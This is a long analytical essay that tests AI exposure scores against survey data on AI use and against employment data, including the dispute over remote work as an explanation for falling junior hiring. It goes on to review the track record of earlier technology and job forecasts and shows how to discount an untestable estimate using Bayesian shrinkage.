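A survey avoids some of these problems because it includes people who don't use AI. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed US workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, asked which ones they did, and asked which of those they regularly used generative AI for. They then measured how much of the variation in AI use each of six exposure scores explained. The result can range from 0 percent, where the score doesn't help predict how many people use AI, to 100 percent, where it predicts the number exactly.

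| Score | Variation explained across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (E1 only) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Beta (half credit for E2) | 40% | 34% |
| Zeta (full credit for E2) | 50% | 44% |
| Felten's abilities index (2021) | 53% | – |
| Webb's patent measure (2020) | 23% | – |
| A 2018 score for machine learning | 0.6% | – |

Zeta does best of the three 2023 scores, and alpha is nearly useless. That seems to contradict the Claude records, where E1 tasks dominate. One possible reason is the misclassified editing. Another is that by 2025 developers had built much of the software that E2 tasks require, which raters in 2023 had to imagine. For ranking occupations by likely AI use, giving E2 tasks full credit now looks better than giving them the usual half.

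Felten's index does slightly better than zeta, even though it predates ChatGPT and rates abilities rather than tasks. If it predicts chatbot use as well as task-by-task ratings do, those ratings may not contain much information specific to language models.

The scores are much worse at predicting individual people's use of AI. A worker's exact occupation explains only 18 percent of the variation in who uses AI, and zeta explains 8 percent. The task explains 11 percent of the variation in whether a given worker uses AI for a given task, and the task and the worker's identity together explain 44 percent. Some people use AI for most of their tasks, while others with the same tasks don't use it at all. People who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users. This suggests that experience matters, although people who are keen on AI probably also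 start using it earlier.

Some of Zeta's largest errors are in clerical jobs. It predicts that 54 percent of receptionists and 61 percent of medical secretaries use AI, but the actual figures are 8 and 17 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, fixed procedures and weak incentives hold clerical workers back. Zeta's predictions are too low for some other jobs. It predicts that 39 percent of special education teachers use AI, but 71 percent do, perhaps because they have more freedom to organise their work. The figure for construction equipment operators is 61 percent, three times the prediction. They are unlikely to use AI more than receptionists do, so this result is probably noise, as the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents.

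### Adding costs and wages

Exposure ratings estimate whether AI could do a task faster, but not whether using it would be profitable. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index that includes both. In a survey of German employees linked to information about their workplaces, exposure alone explained 14 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations, while the index explained almost 60 percent.

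The idea behind it is comparative advantage. In its simplest form, a firm uses AI for a task when:

AI's output per hour ÷ hourly cost of using AI > worker's output per hour ÷ hourly wage

AI can be cheaper than one translator but not another, even when both have the same exposure score. Suppose AI can produce a usable translation for €3 a page, including the cost of checking it, and both translators earn €30 an hour. AI is cheaper than the one who finishes six pages an hour, at €5 a page, but not the one who finishes twelve, at €2.50 a page.

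Lindenlaub and colleagues estimate how productive workers are relative to their pay and convert existing exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity on each task. Nobody publishes the cost of using AI for a given task, so the researchers infer it from adoption. If few people use AI for a task it does well, the model assigns a high cost to using it there, perhaps because the output needs checking or carries legal risk.

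The index uses adoption to predict adoption, so the 60 percent is less impressive than it looks. A harder test would be to infer the costs from one group of workers or one year and predict adoption in another. Still, few would dispute that cost matters, and the index differs substantially from exposure scores for about 30 percent of workers. Multiplying exposure by wages therefore probably counts a good deal of work where AI would not be worth its cost.

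The 14 percent is also far below the 40 to 50 percent for beta and zeta in the American survey. The gap may be partly because the German survey dates from 2024, when fewer people used AI, and because matching American occupation scores to German jobs adds errors. Still, a score that works reasonably well in one country can do badly in another.

### What has happened to jobs

Testing the scores against jobs requires an extra assumption about how saving time affects employment. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return, her firm might employ fewer accountants, or it might cut its prices and take on more clients. A score could therefore be accurate about the time saved without predicting the change in employment.

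Several teams have tested exposure scores against jobs data anyway. Massenkoff and McCrory compared US unemployment among workers with the highest observed exposure and workers with none. Observed exposure counts only feasible tasks that people use Claude for at work. They also counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering millions of US workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), and have since extended the data to June 2026. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues looked at job adverts and at people leaving work in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment using five exposure measures in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, a study from the Economic Innovation Group.

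| Study | What it measured | Result | Effect it could have detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment, most exposed against unexposed | No clear change | About 1 percentage point |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Young people starting exposed jobs | 14% below 2022 | About 14% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds | 19% gap by June 2026 | 15% (the gap a year earlier) and probably less |
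| Hartley and colleagues | Job adverts and separations | No significant effect | Large-scale displacement |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Unemployment, most exposed against the rest | Relative rise of 0.2 to 0.3 points under two measures | About 0.2 to 0.3 points |

The null results rule out a disaster for jobs, but not much else. Unemployment in Massenkoff and McCrory's most exposed group was about 3 percent, and it would have had to rise by a third relative to the unexposed group before they could be confident of an effect. They would easily have detected a white-collar recession on the scale of the Great Recession, when unemployment doubled. Hartley and colleagues found that job adverts in exposed occupations had fallen slightly and separations had risen slightly, as expected if AI were replacing people, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

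In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked whether the data could exclude the extreme case in which employers had turned every hour saved by AI into lost employment. Workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. In the extreme case, employment would fall by 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of working time that people spend using AI. Meng and Chen's re-estimate of a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale is consistent with a fall of up to 0.39 percent, so it can't exclude the extreme case. Neither can a second re-estimate, which gave 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. These calculations assume that AI time rises in proportion to observed exposure, and Meng and Chen chose some details after seeing the results. But they show why a headline such as "AI has not affected jobs" goes too far. People haven't used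 AI for enough of their working time for ordinary employment data to show much.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main results even show unemployment rising less for the workers most exposed to AI. Under Felten's index, it rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025 for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed fifth. Only two of the five measures showed exposed workers doing relatively worse, and both came from asking a language model to rate the tasks. An analyst would have reported a small effect of AI on unemployment using either of those two measures, but none using Felten's.

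Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their measure with official projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points more observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such link. This is weak confirmation because a projection isn't an outcome, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections were little better than extending existing trends. The government's analysts could also see in 2025 that people were using AI to write code, so their projections may not be an independent check. When Yin and Ogut weighted each occupation by its share of the workforce instead of its share of Claude conversations, the link between exposure and projected growth weakened by 45 percent.

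### The gap among young workers

The largest effect in the table comes from payroll data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 percent in other occupations. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19 percent gap, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employers seem to be hiring fewer young people instead of dismissing more.

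Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and give reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Massenkoff and McCrory's 14 percent fall is in the same direction but barely statistically significant, and young people who don't start an exposed job may have found a different job or gone back to university.

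Two kinds of evidence on actual AI use conflict. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, cite research finding that US firms that recruited people to bring generative AI into the business then employed fewer junior staff because they hired more slowly. In Denmark, according to Meng and Chen, the decline among young workers was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, the decline should be largest where people use it most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that the Danish researchers concluded AI adoption isn't the main cause.

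### Desk work by another name

The rival explanation is that exposure scores mostly identify desk jobs, which have had an unusual few years for other reasons. Rai compared the scores for 773 occupations with measures of the abilities each job needs. Felten's index correlates at 0.85 with cognitive ability and −0.91 with manual ability, and the 2023 GPT-4 ratings correlate at 0.70 and −0.83. The two scores correlate at 0.86 with each other.

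Higher scores also go with higher pay, but the link reverses among jobs with similar cognitive content. Webb's patent measure is almost uncorrelated with the other two, and its modest link with pay doesn't reverse.

This doesn't make the scores wrong. Language models are good at reading and writing, so any sensible rating would give high scores to jobs that consist of reading and writing. But the scores can't be used to separate the effects of AI from anything else that affects desk workers as a group. They could predict AI use fairly well just by identifying the people who sit at computers all day. Henseke and colleagues find that their British index adds some predictive information to the established scores, so it probably captures a bit more than who works at a computer.

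One simple check is to apply the scores to years before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed occupations also lost ground relative to others around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. High scores evidently go to occupations where employers cut back on hiring young people in bad times, whatever the cause.

The timing of the latest decline raises similar doubts. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that unemployment risk in highly exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. Adverts for software developers peaked at about the same time, after a pandemic hiring boom. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that Iscenko and Millet (2026) found a similar pattern in job adverts, which they think fits rising interest rates better than the launch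 of language models.

Most of the job studies compare exposed and unexposed workers before and after ChatGPT and attribute the change in the gap to AI. This works only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Ogut and Yin tested that assumption in US census survey data for 2015 to 2024 and rejected it, mainly because the pandemic had changed who was working in 2020 and 2021. They do not treat their own estimates as effects of AI.

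Similar results from several countries don't settle the question either. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues) found that early-career employment at large firms fell more in exposed groups after 2022, by similar amounts in the United States and the European Union. That makes an explanation specific to the United States less likely, but Europe also had a pandemic, higher interest rates and a shift to remote work.

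### Remote work against AI

Lambert and Schindler tested remote work directly. Working from home makes it harder to supervise and train beginners, so firms may prefer experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones with high AI scores, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures.

Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and remote work each seem to explain the decline in junior hiring when considered separately. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. Two standard deviations is roughly the difference in remote work between carpenters and financial analysts. For analysts, the additional fall means that about one in twenty new hires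 was a senior person instead of a junior one.

Putting the AI scores and the remote-work measure into the same calculation in effect compared jobs with similar AI scores but different scope for remote work, and jobs with similar scope for remote work but different AI scores. The remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Results were similar for firms and regions that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022.

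Henseke and colleagues have since found much the same in Britain. They used scores from nine AI models, and with each model's scores they found that job adverts in exposed occupations fell after 2022. Once they allowed for how easily people could do each job from home, seven of the nine sets of scores showed a significant rise and two showed a small fall, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

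The question may not be settled, because AI scores and remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Only about 40 percent of the variation in AI scores is therefore independent of remote work (1 − 0.77² = 0.41). Estimating both effects together makes the AI estimate about 1.6 times as uncertain as it would be if the two were unrelated. But Lambert and Schindler's AI estimate also got smaller, which the loss of precision can't fully explain.

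The remote-work measure is also better than the AI measure. It is the share of an occupation's job adverts that offer at least one remote day a week, so it reflects what employers do, while the AI measure is a 2023 rating of what might be possible. When a regression contains a good measure of one cause and a poor measure of another, it tends to attribute the effects of both to the good one. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations showing that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate for this to explain their result. But the simulations assumed random errors, and the errors in the AI scores aren't random. Receptionists, for example, have a high AI score and less scope for remote work, so they help to separate the two explanations, but only 8 percent of them use AI. If junior hiring held up better in such jobs, that would be evidence against the scores, but not much evidence about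 AI's effects where people use it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains after they control for remote work and exposure to interest rates, and after they leave out technology firms. It kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand work over to AI, a pattern that remote work or interest rates alone wouldn't naturally produce. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, could not rule out interest rates as a cause, because its measure of how sensitive each job is to them was too weak. The two studies in dispute also measure different outcomes, since Lambert and Schindler look at the mix of junior and senior recruits up to 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at how many young people have jobs.

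David Deming, one of the economists behind the worker survey, argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that both sides may be right about different years. In the four countries, the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, and only about one US firm in twenty used AI by early 2024. Remote work could therefore have started the decline. It also moved office work into shared documents, support tickets and message threads, which AI systems could later read. Deming thinks the 2025 release of the coding agent Claude Code would be a better starting date for studies of AI's effects than the release of ChatGPT.

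### Rankings, levels and timing

The evidence supports the rankings best. Occupations with higher beta or zeta scores tend to have more AI users, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.70 across US occupations. The scores are good enough for choosing which broad groups of workers to survey or train first, but less useful for choosing between two office jobs, because they badly overrate clerical work.

The levels of exposure scores remain mostly untested. In Bick and colleagues' data, about 28 percent of workers who do a task with the top zeta rating use AI for it, compared with about 9 percent for a task rated close to zero. Neither figure shows whether those users save half their time, as the top rating implies. Dollar estimates depend on the level of the scores, so a roughly correct ranking of jobs gives very little support to a ceiling of several trillion dollars.

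Exposure scores don't predict when AI will affect jobs, and employment data haven't convincingly shown when any effect began. Junior hiring weakened before many firms used AI. The part of the gap that opened after 2024 is more plausibly an effect of AI, but the record is short. A better test is now possible because Bick and colleagues have published AI use by occupation. Researchers could compare jobs equally suited to remote work and check whether those with more AI use in 2025 lose more young workers by, say, 2028. If they don't, AI is probably not the cause of the decline in junior hiring.

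## What became of earlier estimates

Long before chatbots, economists rated jobs for their exposure to new technology, and consultancies estimated how much the technology could be worth. Some of those estimates are now old enough to check.

### Jobs that could move abroad

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), Blinder estimated that people in other countries could do 22 to 29 percent of US jobs, either already or within a decade or two. He scored 817 occupations by whether the work had to happen in a particular place and how much quality it lost when done remotely. Computer programmers and data entry workers got 100, the highest score, while lawyers and farmers got 25 or less. Other researchers' estimates ranged from 11 to 38 percent.

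The scores were his own judgement. He had wanted to calculate them from O*NET, but its entry for communicating with people outside the organisation covers meetings, letters and phone calls, so it ranked as important for both editors and telemarketers. Another economist's index, based on where in the country an occupation's workers cluster, rated lawyers 96 percent "tradable" and data entry workers 7 percent.

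Blinder did not estimate how many jobs would actually leave, but he wrote that the number would surely be much smaller than the number that could. The research firm Forrester forecast that the US would lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015. Although this forecast gave a number and a date, it is hard to check because nobody kept a reliable count of the jobs that moved.

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared Blinder's scores for 414 occupations with a decade of Census Bureau employment data and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a news report on the 26 occupations in Blinder's top group. Fifteen had added jobs and 11 had lost them, and together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

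By 2017 the occupations that Blinder had rated easiest to move abroad had a higher share of people working at home than other occupations, and the share had also risen the most there. So he seems to have been right about which work people could do at a distance. Readers who took his estimate of 22 to 29 percent as a forecast of job losses were wrong, at least over the first decade.

Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, which runs an online marketplace for remote work, and it presents remote work as good news. The job counts are public, though, so others can repeat the comparison. A bigger weakness is that job growth is an imprecise test of offshoring, because an occupation can send thousands of jobs abroad and still grow if demand rises fast enough. The two occupations with Blinder's top score did shrink, and the number of programmers fell by 41 percent between 2008 and 2018, although some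 of them may have been reclassified as "software developers".

### The 47 percent

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Like Blinder, they meant that the technology might be able to do the work within perhaps a decade or two, and they did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. Many readers still took it as a forecast. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official job projections, describes it as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 percent in 20 years.

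On that reading the estimate looks badly wrong. Employment would have to shrink by roughly a quarter each decade, and between 1999 and 2018 only 15 percent of occupations, which held 9 percent of the jobs, shrank that fast. Nothing like that happened in the first decade after 2013 either. As the paper defines it, though, the 47 percent is a ceiling, and employment figures can't show whether a machine could have done a job that an employer still pays a person to do.

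The same article looked at 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation used as examples, such as truck drivers, cashiers and translators. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs. This counts against the people who chose the examples, but it is a poor test of Frey and Osborne's estimates, which covered about 700 occupations.

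The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, a study of 21 countries, comes closer to a check. Employment grew in every country over the decade it covers. It grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs. The study uses the OECD's own risk ratings. Hyee explains that the OECD created them in response to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate, and that they take more account of how tasks differ within an occupation. The study therefore checks the general approach, not Frey and Osborne's ratings.

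The gap between 6 and 18 percent suggests that such ratings can be used to predict, on average, which jobs will grow slowly. Some of the gap may instead reflect a fall in the number of less educated workers, who hold many of the high-risk jobs. Still, the ranking held up moderately well while the headline estimate did not, which is similar to what researchers have found so far for AI exposure scores.

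### Official job projections

The US government's projections are the best-documented long-range forecasts of jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic describe them as right about direction but hardly better than extending past trends in a straight line.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the projections for 2014 to 2024 got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups. *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, gives a success rate of nearly 70 percent for individual jobs. The bureau's figure is probably higher because errors for single occupations partly cancel out within a group.

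Both figures are less impressive than they look. In the bureau's data on 669 occupations, about 58 percent grew between 1999 and 2018, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right for that same 58 percent. The projections were still somewhat useful for ranking occupations by growth. According to the podcast, the third of jobs with the highest projected growth grew by an average of 57 percent over two decades, and the lowest third by 12 percent.

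The projections are least accurate about the size of changes. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the mix of jobs has changed two to three times as much as projected. The number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, against a projection of 23 percent.

An accurate projection for a group of occupations can hide large errors for individual ones. The bureau projected that the 27 occupations from the automation literature would grow by 7.8 percent as a group, almost exactly what happened, but its projections for some of them were far off.

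| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Retail salespersons | +8% | +1% |

*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a review by the official in charge of the projections, found that they had been fairly accurate on broad trends but had not become more accurate over time.

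### Big data

Official counts exist for employment but not for the value of a technology, so anyone checking an estimate of that value has to estimate the outcome as well.

In 2011 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated the value that big data could create in five areas. Five years later it reviewed those areas in *The age of analytics*. Manufacturing, the European Union's public sector and health care had each captured less than 30 percent of the estimated value. Location-based services and US retail had made the most progress, and the institute notes that both have competitors that began as digital businesses.

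A capture rate is the share of an estimated potential that people had realised by a given date. A rate under 30 percent after five years doesn't show that the 2011 estimate was too high, because the estimated potential had no deadline. The institute concluded that the potential had "not been oversold" and that new opportunities had appeared since 2011. It explained the shortfall by older companies' difficulty in changing their systems and finding skilled staff. That may be true, but the capture rate would also fit an estimate that was three times too high.

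### The Internet of Things

The Internet of Things means sensors and machines connected to computers through a network, such as a thermostat that adjusts itself or a factory pump that reports a fault. In 2015 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that the technology could generate $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) revisited that estimate in *The Internet of Things* and published the old and new figures side by side.

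The 2015 work implied a value of $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion for 2020, as an intermediate point toward its 2025 range. The 2021 review put the 2020 value at $0.74 trillion to $1.6 trillion. The table shows some of the settings that make up the total. The capture rates compare the low ends of the two ranges, and separately the high ends.

| Setting | Expected for 2020, in 2015 | Estimated for 2020, in 2021 | Capture rate, low ends | Capture rate, high ends |
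|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | $350–1,075bn | $140–360bn | 41% | 34% |
| Vehicles | $130–460bn | $70–120bn | 54% | 26% |
| Human health | $60–540bn | $120–280bn | 213% | 51% |
| Home | $60–100bn | $90–160bn | 148% | 159% |
| All nine settings | $1,100–3,600bn | $740–1,600bn | 68% | 44% |

Overall, the value captured in 2020 could be anywhere from 21 to 145 percent of what was expected. The first figure compares the low estimate with the high expectation, and the second compares the high estimate with the low expectation. Chui and colleagues write that $1.6 trillion was captured in 2020, which they place in the lower end of the 2015 scenarios. But $1.6 trillion is the top of their own range for 2020, and the bottom, $0.74 trillion, is below every 2015 scenario. Elsewhere, the same report puts the value generated in 2020 at $1.3 trillion.

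These figures disagree because no one measured the value captured. Chui and colleagues calculated it with the same model that had produced the potential:

value = scale × adoption × impact

Scale is the amount of money a use could affect, adoption is the share of possible users who have put it into full operation, and impact is how much it improves their costs or revenue. Suppose factories spend $100 billion a year on repairs, 20 percent of them use sensors to predict faults, and the sensors cut repair costs by 10 percent. The value captured is $2 billion. Chui and colleagues estimated adoption and impact from the collective judgement of experts in each field, for 2020 as well as later years. If those experts thought 30 percent of factories used the sensors, the estimate would be $3 billion, and no one could disprove it from any company's accounts. The totals also include benefits to consumers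 that no one pays for, which don't appear in GDP.

The direction of the revision is more believable than its size. McKinsey cut its 2025 range to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion even though it had a reputation to protect. The low end fell 28 percent and the high end 44 percent. Slower adoption accounted for three-quarters of the fall in the high end, and smaller benefits per use for the rest. According to the review, the technology was mostly good enough, except in self-driving vehicles, which had proved harder to build than McKinsey expected. But 70 percent of manufacturers hadn't got beyond pilot projects.

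Even to reach the reduced range, the value would have had to roughly quadruple between 2020 and 2025, or grow by about 30 percent a year. Now that 2025 has passed, McKinsey could check both ranges by repeating the exercise, preferably with adoption figures from surveys instead of expert opinion.

### AI's own estimates

Most of the large estimates of AI's economic value are for dates still in the future. In 2017 the accountancy firm PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, and in 2018 McKinsey put the gain at about $13 trillion by the same year, or 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. British firms credit AI with 0.1 to 0.2 points a year since early 2024. That is far below McKinsey's average, but the figure comes from managers in one country and covers a few years, and McKinsey expected the gains to speed up towards 2030. Goldman Sachs and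 McKinsey published their generative AI estimates in 2023, which is too recent to check them.

Companies' actual savings can already be compared with their targets. The consultancy Bain surveyed executives at 951 companies, each with revenue above $100 million, across nine sectors. It finished the survey in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Bain & Company's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* covers all kinds of automation, from older software that copies data between systems to AI agents. Among companies that measured the results, the targets and outcomes were as follows.

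| Cut in costs | Companies aiming for it | Companies that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 11–20% | 37% | 29% |
| 21–30% | 17% | 10% |

If we take the middle of each band, these companies aimed for an average saving of about 14 percent and got about 11 percent, or roughly 80 percent of what they expected. This calculation is crude because it leaves out the fifth of companies outside the three bands, and the bands are wide enough that the true averages could be quite different. The companies that didn't measure their savings may also have done worse.

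*AI Business Value Capture Sits at 38%, Bain Finds* (Blake, 2026) gives a much lower figure. It reports that Bain's October 2026 research, covering 951 companies and 63 business processes, found companies realising only 38 percent of the business value they expected from AI. The spring survey also covered 951 companies, but Bain's own brief on it gives 38 percent as the share of companies whose AI agents need human approval. Blake may be reporting a separate analysis that measured more than cost savings, or may have confused two numbers. Until Bain publishes the 38 percent with its method, the figure is not a sound basis for a budget or for discounting another estimate.

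Survey findings about AI's results also depend on the questions asked. In Bain & Company's *Executive Survey*, executives said that 80 percent of their uses of generative AI had met or exceeded expectations, but only 23 percent could link them to new revenue or lower costs. Both can be true if the expectations weren't about money. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026) reports that almost half of companies now generate value with AI. A year earlier, the firm had described a small elite and a large, struggling majority. Results may well be improving quickly, but a company that gets some value from AI could still be getting 5 percent of what it hoped for.

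### Estimates that were too low

People remember estimates that were too high, such as those for office jobs moving to India, more readily than ones that were too low. Several estimates were too low, including those for data scientists and connected homes. In developed countries, the share of homes using devices such as robot vacuum cleaners for chores had grown from 3 to 10 percent by the time of McKinsey's review, much faster than McKinsey had expected.

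Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have often been too low as well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics article, the speed of AI's progress in the 2010s often surprised even experts. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI's scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best score to reach about 13 percent by the middle of 2022, but it reached about 50 percent.

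The Navier–Stokes solution probably came sooner than most experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected, since the median expert gave only a 60 percent chance of such a result by 2040. AI agents also improved faster than Acemoglu and one of the Remote Labor Index researchers expected.

Estimated ceilings have gone up too. *The age of analytics* cites McKinsey's earlier finding that existing technology could automate 45 percent of work activities. By 2025 Yee and colleagues had raised the figure to 57 percent of work hours. The two measures differ slightly, but language models have added tasks the earlier team couldn't count.

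On this evidence, forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly companies will make money from it. That would explain how one estimate can contain both errors. Self-driving vehicles are a counterexample. They worked in demonstrations in 2005, and writers on automation then named truck driving as a job at risk, but the number of heavy truck drivers in the US grew by 9 percent between 2008 and 2018.

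An estimator who discounts every figure because past ones were too high would sometimes correct the wrong part of the estimate. A low capture rate for the Internet of Things is a reason to be careful with adoption and benefit per user, but not to assume that a task rated as impossible for AI in 2023 is still impossible.

### How far to trust the record

The checks differ a lot in who made them and what they compared the estimate with.

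| Estimate | When it was due | Who checked it | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinder's offshorable jobs | 2017 to 2027 | Ozimek, for Upwork | Census Bureau job counts |
| Frey and Osborne's 47% | 2023 to 2033 | OECD, with its own risk ratings | Employment in 21 countries |
| Official US job projections | Ten years after each one | The bureau itself, and outsiders | Official job counts |
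| Big data's value | No date | McKinsey Global Institute | Its own estimate of value captured |
| Internet of Things' value | 2025 | Chui and colleagues, for McKinsey | Experts' judgement of use and benefits in 2020 |
| Companies' savings targets | Set by each company | The companies, in Bain's survey | Savings that executives reported |

Outsiders can repeat the first three checks with public data. There are only two cases for the value of a technology, both from McKinsey, and neither had an independent measure of the outcome. An average of their capture rates would mostly reflect how McKinsey models new technologies, though it could be mistaken for evidence about new technologies in general.

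Self-scoring can push the result up or down. A high capture rate shows that a consultancy's old estimate was good, while a low one suggests that clients still need help. McKinsey's Internet of Things practice had served more than 350 large clients by 2021. Its review found a low rate in factories, the setting where it expects the most value, and advised companies to change how they operate. Bain, which also sells this sort of advice, reports the same kind of gap.

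Another problem is that some estimates were never revisited. Publishers are more likely to revisit estimates for technologies that are still growing and that they still sell, so estimates for technologies that faded may be missing from the record. Journalists, however, like to revisit famous predictions that failed. It isn't clear which habit has distorted the record more.

Reviews also tend to replace the old estimate with a larger one for a later date. After cutting its range for 2025, McKinsey announced $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion for 2030. The bottom of that range is 41 percent higher than in the original range for 2025, and the top is 14 percent higher. Five more years of growth could justify the increase. But a reader who saw only the 2015 and 2021 headlines would think the outlook had improved, when McKinsey had lowered its forecast for 2025.

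Bain & Company published a survey that found disappointing savings around the start of June 2026. In September it published *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026), which covers the period to 2035. Profits "at stake" may only move from one company to another, so the figure can't be compared with the savings that companies failed to achieve. It is also unclear what result would show the estimate was wrong, since profits always move between companies.

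Definitions can change before an estimate can be checked. The notes to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) list four definitions of "using AI" since 2017. The first meant using it at scale or in a core part of the business, and the latest means regular use in at least one function. The share of organisations counted as using AI rose from 20 percent in 2017 to 89 percent in 2026, and nobody can say exactly how much of that rise is real. Anyone checking the 2030 estimates will have the same difficulty unless the publishers keep asking the old questions.

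## How much to discount a figure that cannot be tested

A manager who has to set a training budget this month can't wait until 2030 to learn whether AI will raise output by 7 percent, and an estimate without a date or a threshold can't be checked even then. She can still work out how much such an estimate should change her own forecast, though she'll have to supply some of the inputs herself.

### What a large number tells the reader

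A published figure should change a forecast only to the extent that the publisher would have printed something else if the truth were different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts it this way:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this figure if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the gain from AI will be large, which is odds of 0.25. A firm that sells AI advice then publishes a large estimate. She guesses that the firm would do this 90 percent of the time if the gain were going to be large, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Multiplying her odds by the ratio of those two percentages, 1.125, raises them to 0.28, which is a probability of 22 percent. If the same estimate came from a body that would publish it 90 percent of the time if the gain were going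 to be large and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, her probability would rise to 69 percent.

She can base these guesses on the publisher's earlier reports. McKinsey's finding that AI probably doesn't explain Britain's recent productivity growth doesn't help the firm sell AI projects, so its large figures are slightly better evidence than those of a firm that has only ever published large ones. A report with an almost uninformative headline figure can also contain useful inputs, such as a survey of current use.

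### The shrinkage calculation

The discount is easiest to calculate with logarithms, because these estimates tend to be wrong by a multiple. On a log scale, an estimate that is double the true value is as far off as one that is half the true value.

Suppose the manager's own forecast, her prior, is that AI will raise output by 1 percent over ten years, with about a two-in-three chance that the gain is between half and double that. This is a spread of 0.7, measured as the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the gain. A consultancy estimates 7 percent, and she gives this an error of 1.4, meaning a two-in-three chance that it is within a factor of four of the truth.

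weight on the report = 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 1.4²) = 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 1.96) = 0.2

new forecast = 1% × (7 ÷ 1)^0.2 ≈ 1.5%

The report claims seven times her prior, and it raises her forecast by half. Other inputs give other answers:

| Prior gain | Prior spread | Report's error | Weight on report | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 1.1% |
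| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.38 | 5.7% |

As the error grows, the forecast moves back toward 1 percent. If a publisher would print a large number whatever the truth, its figure has, in effect, unlimited error and gets zero weight.

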